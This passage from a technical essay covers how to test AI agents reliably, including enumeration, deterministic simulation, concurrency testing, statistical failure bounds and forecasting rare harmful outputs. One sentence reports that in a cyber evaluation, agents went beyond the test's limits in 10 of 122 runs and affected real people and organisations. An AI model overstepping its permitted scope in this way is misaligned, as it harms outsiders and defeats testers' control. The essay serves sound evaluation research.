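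A tester can estimate an average score accurately without finding every rare failure, though. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the institute's testing framework, lists skipping the remaining repeats after consistent results as a common use of early stopping. If testers stop after five passes, they will miss the failure in a state with a q of 6.3% about 72% of the time. To address this risk for rare successes, the optstop tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. To get the same protection for rare failures, a tester would probably have to score each failure as a "success".

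### How many ways an agent can behave

A tester could try to run every behaviour possible from a state instead of repeating the state blindly. Winikoff and Cranefield counted these behaviours for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, such as the waste-disposal robot. Each goal has several alternative plans, and each plan consists of actions and further goals. The goals and plans form a tree, and a behaviour is one complete path through it, including which actions fail on the way.

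One of their examples is an agent with the goal of going home, which can take the train, cycle or catch the bus. Suppose each plan is a single action that can succeed or fail. If the agent tries one plan and then gives up, there are three successful behaviours and three failed ones.

Most agents of this type handle a failure by trying another plan. With three plans, the agent can then succeed at the first attempt in three ways, at the second in 3 × 2 = 6 ways, and at the third in another six. It can also fail at all three plans in six orders. The total rises from six behaviours to 21 because a failed plan can now lead to several longer behaviours.

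In a larger tree, every sub-goal has its own set of recoveries, and the numbers for successive sub-goals multiply. The next table covers agents with two plans per goal, two sub-goals in each plan above the lowest level, and one action before, between and after the sub-goals. The last row gives Winikoff and Cranefield's counts, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Levels of goals | Without failure handling: successful, failed | With failure handling: successful, failed |
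|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 2 | 8, 26 | 1,024, 1,922 |
| 3 | 128, 614 | 6.33 × 10¹², 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The agent in the last row has only 62 actions in its program. Another of their examples, with 627 actions, has more than 10¹⁸⁵ behaviours.

Failure handling makes the agent more reliable even though it adds many ways to fail. In one example, the agent has four levels of goals, three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, and each action fails 1% of the time. The agent fails to reach its main goal in 55% of runs without failure handling and in 0.006% with it. A tester would need about 50,000 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the agent with failure handling fail at least once.

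"Failed" here means only that the agent did not reach its goal. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a successful run can still be wrong, for example when a traffic controller turns every light at a junction green. An agent may also be right to give up. The counts therefore measure how much behaviour there is to check, not how much of it is faulty.

Most of these behaviours involve several failed actions. In the tree with two levels, only 8 of the 2,946 behaviours have no failed action, 80 have at most one, and 426 have at most two. A tester who can deliberately make actions fail could enumerate those 80 or 426 behaviours first. This limits the number of failed actions in a run, much as a covering array limits the number of parameters in a combination.

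All-edges coverage, a weaker criterion, cuts the number of tests much further because it requires them to take every branch of the program at least once, but not every sequence of branches. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculates that the agent with 62 actions needs 141 tests under this criterion instead of about 2.5 × 10¹³, and the agent with 627 actions needs 10,777. Turning off failure handling hardly changes these numbers, because each recovery adds only a few branches, even if it adds many histories. His earlier paper, *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), gave lower counts of 78 and 4,767 for the same two examples.

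Winikoff describes all-edges coverage as a minimum. An agent's next action can depend on everything it has done before, so a test that takes a branch after one history may not show what happens when the agent takes the same branch after a different history.

### Recording and controlling every random choice

Another solution is to make the agent deterministic for testing by controlling every random choice. The initial state and the list of choices then fully determine the run, so each choice works like an extra parameter. In the earlier example, the basic robot's choice between two locations decides whether it gets stuck or picks endlessly. A tester who controls that choice is certain to see both errors in two runs, while a tester who leaves it random needs six runs for a 95% chance of seeing both.

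Oskar Wickström applied this idea to Amp, a coding agent that he was working on at the company Sourcegraph. Users had reported corrupted conversations and endless waiting, which were nearly impossible to reproduce by hand. Wickström (2025), in *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST*, describes a test program for the part of Amp that manages a conversation. (DST stands for deterministic simulation testing.) It removes the uncontrolled variation as follows:

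1. The test program replaces the language model, the tools and all other input and output with simulated versions.
2. It replaces the clock with a fake one, so that it decides when each delayed operation runs.
3. It generates a random sequence of user actions, such as sending a message, cancelling, resuming or waiting. It also adds random delays and errors to the replies from the model and the tools.
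4. At the end, it approves any tool requests that still need permission and runs the clock forward until nothing is left to do.
5. It then checks that the agent is idle and that the conversation data is valid.

All random choices come from a single list of random bytes. When a test fails, the program prints a command that contains these bytes, which a developer can use to repeat the run exactly. A more common approach is to store only a seed, the number from which a random generator computes all its output. Wickström chose the list because a tester can change one part of it without changing the rest, which could help to simplify a failing run or search for similar ones.

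After about a week of work, the tests had found several bugs:

- Amp started using tools before the model had finished sending all its tool requests. This could split the results across the wrong messages, after which the model's provider rejected every further request. A user message that arrived at the wrong moment could have the same effect.
- When a user rejected a tool request from a subagent, a helper that the main agent had started, the subagent might never report that it had finished. The main agent then waited forever.
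- If a user let a blocked tool continue and then cancelled immediately, Amp did not always cancel the tool properly. Wickström had not yet found the cause, but he could reproduce the failure whenever he wanted.

The tests also showed that an earlier fix for an infinite loop had missed a case. They found most of the bugs within a second, but usually took about a minute to find the one involving the cancelled tool.

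These tests simulated the model's replies, so they could only find faults in the program around the model. They could reveal that Amp mishandled a cancelled request, but not that the model tended to request the wrong tool. A tester can record a real model's replies and replay them to study a failure, but still has to sample the model repeatedly to find out how often it gives such replies.

### Searching the order of events

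A tester who controls the timing of concurrent parts still faces a huge number of possible orders. Winikoff and Cranefield give the number of ways two parallel sequences of l steps each can interleave as (2l)!/(l! × l!). This is 184,756 for ten steps each and about 10²⁹ for fifty.

Choosing at random which part of an agent moves next is a poor way to search the possible orders of steps. Suppose a failure occurs only if part A finishes all fifty of its steps before part B begins. If a coin toss decides which part moves at each step, the chance of this is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Yet the failure depends on only one condition, that A's last step comes before B's first.

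The number of such conditions is the *depth* of a bug, meaning the smallest number of constraints on the order of events that is enough to trigger it. Probabilistic Concurrency Testing (PCT), a method from 2010, searches for bugs of a chosen depth d. If the program has n concurrent parts and takes at most k steps in total, each run works like this:

1. Give the parts a random order of priority.
2. Pick d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
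3. At each step, run the part with the highest priority that is not waiting for something.
4. At a change point, lower the priority of the part that is about to act, so that it ranks below all the starting priorities.

If the input can trigger a bug of depth d, each run finds it with a probability of at least:

1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹)

The factor n is there because the right part has to get the right starting priority, and each factor of k is there because a change point has to fall on the right step. The bug above has depth 1, so PCT finds it in at least half the runs.

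A bug of depth 2 could resemble the one Wickström found with badly timed user messages. Suppose one part of an agent writes tool results into a conversation and another adds user messages. A message added between the first and second results corrupts the data. PCT finds the bug if the part that writes results starts with the higher priority and the change point falls just before the second result. With two parts and 100 steps in total, the chance of finding it is at least 1/(2 × 100), or 1 in 200.

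This guarantee gives the tester a lower bound on q before any failure has occurred. With q = 1/200, the formula for repeats gives 598 runs for a 95% chance of finding any particular bug of depth 2, although there are 10²⁹ possible orders. A bug of depth 3 could take about 60,000 runs. These are worst-case figures, and PCT often needs fewer runs because many different orders trigger the same bug.

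PCT's guarantee covers only the order of events, for one input at a time. If a failure also depends on what a language model writes, the tester has to control the model's replies too, or multiply the guaranteed probability by the probability that the model writes a reply that allows the failure. Like covering arrays, PCT works well only if most failures need few conditions.

### The objection that agents have no stable state

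All of these methods assume that a tester can return the agent to the same initial state. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that newer agents undermine this assumption. An agent with a lasting memory is "not the same test article" from one week to the next, even if nobody has changed its program. An agent may also gain tools after testing, and it chooses which sources to consult, so the tester cannot list all its inputs in advance.

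Variation accumulates during a run because the output of each step becomes the input of the next. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of departing from the usual course, about 64% of runs will depart from it at least once. The same initial state can therefore lead to many different runs.

Richard and colleagues base this objection on a review of 240 documented testing practices and on reasoning about the properties of agents. They acknowledge that they did no experiments. They also accept that testers can still support limited claims, for example about an agent with a restricted mission whose variation between runs they have measured.

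Sandboxed tasks, which cut the agent off from the outside world, show that such limited claims are possible. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports on a simulated company network that AISI built. With the internet switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the task in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that were not interrupted, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time as 5 hours and 18 minutes and its median as about 15 hours. An oracle that checks only the outcome would treat all 12 runs as alike, even though they took very different amounts of time.

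Twelve runs are too few to rule out occasional failures, since an agent that fails 6.3% of runs would pass all twelve 46% of the time. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The resulting initial state was repeatable, but it was not the one on the testers' list, so the results do not show how the models would perform from the intended one.

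The objection is much stronger when an agent has access to the outside world. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI found that agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and some of their actions affected real people and organisations. Testers can't return the outside world to its initial state before the next run.

Memory is less of an obstacle, because a tester can save it along with the files and settings and restore it before each run. In the evaluation that produced the 6.3% rate, most runs started from a written summary of earlier work, like those agents use when a task becomes too long for the model to read in full. This let the testers start a model in the middle of a long task without running the earlier part.

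There is no complete list of the memories an agent might accumulate, so enumeration can cover only those the tester has saved or written. Random testing does not need a complete list, and the tester can sample memories saved from agents in service. But the sample goes out of date as the agents' memories and tools change.

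## Judging whether a test budget is sufficient

A test campaign may find no failures either because the agent is reliable or because the budget was too small to expose its faults. To tell these apart, the tester needs to know how high the failure rate could still be after a clean result.

### What a clean set of random tests shows

Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and n independent random tests have all passed. The chance of this was (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used earlier to plan the number of tests for a known p. Here p is unknown, so the tester looks for the value at which only 5% of campaigns would come out clean. For small p, this is:

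p ≈ ln 20/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the agent could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests cannot show that.

If one of the n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, it rises to 6.3/n. A tester who repairs the agent after a failure has a new program and should test it on new initial states, because they wrote the repair to make one of the old tests pass.

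The limit applies to real use only if the tests start from each initial state as often as users do. If only half of the tests follow those frequencies, as in the mixture of two generators described earlier, n clean tests give a limit of 6/n for real use.

### What a completed enumeration shows

If a deterministic agent passes from every initial state within the bound, and the oracle is right, it can fail only when it starts outside the bound. Its failure rate is therefore at most the probability of starting there. Suppose someone repairs the cart's counter and the cart then passes from all 1,000 states. If one trip in 5,000 starts with more than ten parcels, doors or minutes, the cart fails on at most one trip in 5,000.

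The tester can estimate the probability that a trip starts outside the bound without running the cart. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen recorded trips started outside it, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the share of trips that do. Random testing would require 10,000 runs of the cart to get the same limit.

A tester can also combine enumeration with random testing. Suppose 1% of trips start outside the bound. The tester enumerates the 1,000 states inside it and runs 300 random tests outside it, sampling states as often as they occur in use. If all 1,300 runs pass, the upper limit on the failure rate outside the bound is 1%. Only 1% of trips start there, so the limit for all trips is 0.01%. Random testing alone would need 30,000 passing tests to reach the same limit.

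A use can also fall outside the bound because of a factor the parameters leave out. Winikoff lists several assumptions about such factors for his robot, including that nothing blocks its path and that it never breaks down. It is also easy to leave out how people interact with the system. He cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992, in which software errors caused no more than 3% of the deaths and faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90%.

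### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems need a failure rate far below 3/n for any practical n. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Showing the required rate with 95% confidence would take three billion missions without a failure, or three times as long.

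One shortcut is to repair each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

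Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than in service. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure falls to 1.3 years. They consider this irrelevant for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs per second, but it matters for simulated agents. The next table shows how many clean random tests a tester needs, how long they take at the speed of Winikoff's enumeration (74 microseconds per run), and what they cost at SpecOps's average of $0.73 per test of a language-model agent:

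| Tolerated failure rate | Clean tests needed | Simulated robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.02 seconds | $220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.2 seconds | $2,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 seconds | $22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 minutes | $2.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2.6 days | $2.2 billion |

A tester could thus spend a long weekend running simulations and show a failure rate of one in a billion for the simulated robot. This would be weak evidence about a real robot, because the chance of an error in the simulation, the oracle or the assumed frequencies of use is far higher than one in a billion.

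According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. To demonstrate reliability that high, a developer also needs other evidence, such as a completed enumeration or a proof.

### Calibrating random tests against an enumeration

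The 3/n limit assumes nothing about what kinds of errors an agent has. A tester who has enumerated every initial state within a small bound also has a list of the error classes found there, and can check how often a random test suite of a given size finds all of them. If suites of that size nearly always do, the tester has some reason to use them where enumeration is impractical.

Winikoff's confidence in 1,000 tests rested on a single suite of that size that found all four error classes, which is weak evidence. If a suite finds every class with probability s, then m independent suites all succeed with probability sᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate that m successes in a row support with 95% confidence:

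| Successful suites in a row | Success rate they support |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% |
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 14 | At least 81% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

One successful suite of 1,000 tests shows only that such suites succeed at least 5% of the time. To support a success rate of 95%, a tester needs 59 suites if all of them succeed, or 93 if one misses a class. Winikoff's program ran 1,000 tests in under half a second, so 59 suites would have taken less than half a minute.

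Under the settings assumed earlier for Winikoff's generator, his conclusion was right, since about 99.98% of suites of 1,000 tests find all four classes. The share falls to 96% for suites of 400, 81% for suites of 200 and 52% for suites of 100. With a single suite of 100, he could easily have found all four classes by luck and concluded that 100 tests were enough. Repeating the comparison a few times would have exposed the mistake.

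A suite size that works within a small bound may not work within a larger one. The earlier calculation showed that a larger grid makes the stuck robot easier to find. The cart's failure, however, becomes rarer if each parameter runs to 20 instead of 10, because only one of 8,000 states then fails. To check whether a failure gets easier or harder to find as the bound grows, the tester can enumerate the states within two or three small bounds and compare how many tests each bound needs.

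Calibration also requires errors to find. If the enumeration finds none, the tester can plant faults in the agent and count how many suites detect them. Malaiya warned that planted faults are usually easier to find than real ones, so this count will tend to overstate how well the suites detect real faults.

### The chance that the next test shows something new

Good-Turing estimation needs no enumeration. It estimates the chance that the next random test will show a behaviour that no earlier test has shown. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented it while they were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The estimate is:

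number of behaviours seen exactly once/number of tests

Suppose a tester sorts 200 runs of an agent by what the agent did. Five behaviours occurred 120, 45, 20, 8 and 3 times, and four others occurred once each. The estimated chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is 4/200, or 2%.

This works because each of the 200 runs can be treated as a new run and compared with the other 199. Its behaviour is absent from the others only if it occurred once, which is true of four runs, or 2%. The 201st run should therefore have about a 2% chance of showing a behaviour that the first 200 did not.

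An error class that no test has revealed would count as a new behaviour, so its probability is part of the estimated 2%. If all 200 runs passed, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. This figure is lower than the 2% and also firmer, because the 2% is only an estimate. Good-Turing estimation is more useful once some tests have failed and the tester wants to know whether further error classes remain.

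The estimate depends on what the tester counts as a behaviour. Transcripts of a language-model agent are rarely identical, so if each one counts as its own behaviour, the estimate will stay close to 100% however long testing continues. If the tester records only "passed" or "failed", the estimate will soon drop to zero. Recording which tools the agent used and how the run ended is a reasonable compromise. For the waste-disposal robot, the record needs to include how the run ended, because a stuck robot follows the same plans as a successful one until it halts.

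Testers of ordinary software usually record which parts of the program each run reaches. Because one run reaches many parts, the estimate can be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which four parts have each been reached once after 99 runs, giving an estimate of 4%. The hundredth run then takes a rare, long path through about a thousand new parts. The estimate jumps to 1,021/100, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

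Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one such part instead of counting the parts. In the example there are three such runs, so the estimate is 3%. They tested both versions by feeding random inputs to eight real programs. These are their results from one campaign on FreeType, a program library that draws fonts:

| Testing time | Parts reached exactly once | Runs containing such a part | Runs that reached something new in an equally long continuation |
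|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

Counting runs predicted the number of discoveries almost exactly, while counting parts gave a figure up to seven times too high. Counting runs was less accurate when discoveries were very rare. For the image library libpng, it predicted nine further discoveries after six hours, but there was only one. Across the eight programs, the median error from counting runs was a fifth of that from counting parts. A tester who stops when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold would waste about seven times as much testing by counting parts as by counting runs.

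### When each test depends on earlier ones

Good-Turing estimation assumes that all tests come independently from one fixed distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they keep inputs that reached something new and vary them. Suppose the cart stops in the corridor in one run, and the fuzzer then tries 50 similar states in which it stops again. The behaviour now has a count of 51 instead of 1 and no longer contributes to the estimate. But its discovery may have led the fuzzer to a region with many unseen behaviours, in which case the chance of finding something new has risen even though the estimate has fallen.

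*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposes corrections for this underestimate. One counts only the runs since the fuzzer last added an input to its collection. Another makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer selects that input.

Methods that spread tests apart can distort the estimate in the opposite direction. Adaptive random testing avoids states similar to those already tested, so it would tend to produce many behaviours that occur only once. For either kind of method, the simplest remedy is to set aside part of the budget for independent random tests and calculate both the estimate and the 3/n limit from those tests alone.

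### Forecasting rarer failures from near misses

The methods so far treat every passing run as the same. If an agent acts differently from the same initial state, the tester can also measure how close each state comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues use this information to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Their initial states are queries to a language model, and each query has its own probability q of producing a harmful answer. The method has four steps:

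1. Estimate q for each of, say, 1,000 test queries, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest q.
3. Fit a line that shows how the highest q grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The line is straight on a doubly logarithmic scale, so if q is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a q of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a q of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its previous size, so the most dangerous of 10,000 queries should have a q of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 a q of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

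Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest q among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the ten most dangerous.

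These forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which will not hold if attackers adapt their questions to the model. They also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the most dangerous. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have been too expensive.

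The method does not work for a deterministic agent, because its q is always 0 or 1 and there are no near misses to extrapolate from. For a language-model agent, it would be expensive. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million answers in total. A million agent runs at $0.73 each would cost $730,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast that starts by estimating each query's risk more efficiently, which could reduce this cost.

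### Selecting tasks for a language-model agent

When runs are this expensive, a tester may want to choose the most informative ones. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks from ten public agent benchmarks. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark to work out what each subset would have shown, without running any agents themselves.

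The table gives their results when each method chose 100 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Running all 500 tasks cost about $225. Category partition sorts the tasks by features such as source, length and whether they mention an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. The method in the last row used a language model to rate each task's difficulty on several factors, then chose the hardest tasks. All figures are medians over 13 agents.

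| Method | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 3.3 percentage points | $45 |
| Adaptive random | 27.4 | 2.1 percentage points | $46 |
| Category partition | 29.0 | 1.8 percentage points | $47 |
| Hardest tasks, as rated by a language model | 53.0 | 25.8 percentage points | $80 |

Choosing the hardest tasks revealed almost twice as many failures as random selection, but an agent that failed about 27% of all tasks would appear to fail more than half of them. Across the ten benchmarks, all six difficulty-based methods found significantly more failures than random selection and estimated the success rate significantly less accurately.

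The advantage of the hardest tasks over random ones in finding failures is smaller when measured in money, because agents take longer over hard tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, finding each failure cost about $1.50 with the hardest tasks and $1.64 with random ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark with several programming languages, the hardest tasks cost more per failure, about $2.35 compared with $1.95. Selecting hard tasks therefore helps most when the limit is on the number of runs rather than on spending.

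Category partition gave the most accurate estimate on five of the ten benchmarks and was significantly better than random selection overall. But it did worse on a benchmark of competitive programming problems, where its error was 13.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

These results concern common failures. Even on the easiest benchmark, the typical agent failed 27% of the tasks, so the results are not evidence that a language model can predict which initial states trigger a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Such failures come from combinations that look harmless, and a judge that looks for difficult tasks may well miss them. A tester can select hard tasks to find failures early and draw a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate accurately.

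### A worked choice

Suppose a deterministic agent has six parameters with five values each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 initial states. A run costs $0.73, the budget is $5,000, and the agent's owner will tolerate one failure in 1,000 uses. The tester has three options:

| Method | Runs | Cost | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | 15,625 | $11,400 | No failure anywhere within the bound |
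| 3-way covering array | About 300 | $220 | Probably no failure within the bound that depends on three parameters or fewer |
| Random tests with the frequencies of use | 3,000 | $2,200 | A failure rate of at most 0.1% in use, with 95% confidence |

Full enumeration would take more than twice the test budget. The covering array needs few tests, but it doesn't provide a failure rate and could miss a failure that depends on four parameters. Only the random tests meet the owner's requirement within the budget.

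A stricter requirement would change the choice. Enumeration takes N runs regardless of the tolerated failure rate, while random testing takes 3 divided by that rate. They take the same number of runs when the tolerated rate is 3/N, or about one failure in 5,200 uses for this agent. If the owner tolerated only one failure in 10,000 uses, random testing would take 30,000 runs and enumeration would take fewer. However, enumeration would meet the requirement only if fewer than one use in 10,000 began outside the bound.

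If the agent were not deterministic, enumeration would have to test every state several times. Random testing would still need 3,000 tests, because each one already samples the variation in the agent's behavior.

The tester also has to allow for failures during testing. An agent that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the tolerated rate, has just a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. It therefore makes sense to run the covering array first, so that any failure it finds can be repaired before the more expensive random tests begin. One round of both methods takes 3,300 runs and costs about $2,400, so the $5,000 budget covers a second round with new random states after a repair. If exactly one of the 3,000 random tests in that second round fails, the budget will have been insufficient, because the tester can only claim a failure rate of at most 0.16%, which is above the tolerated 0.1%.
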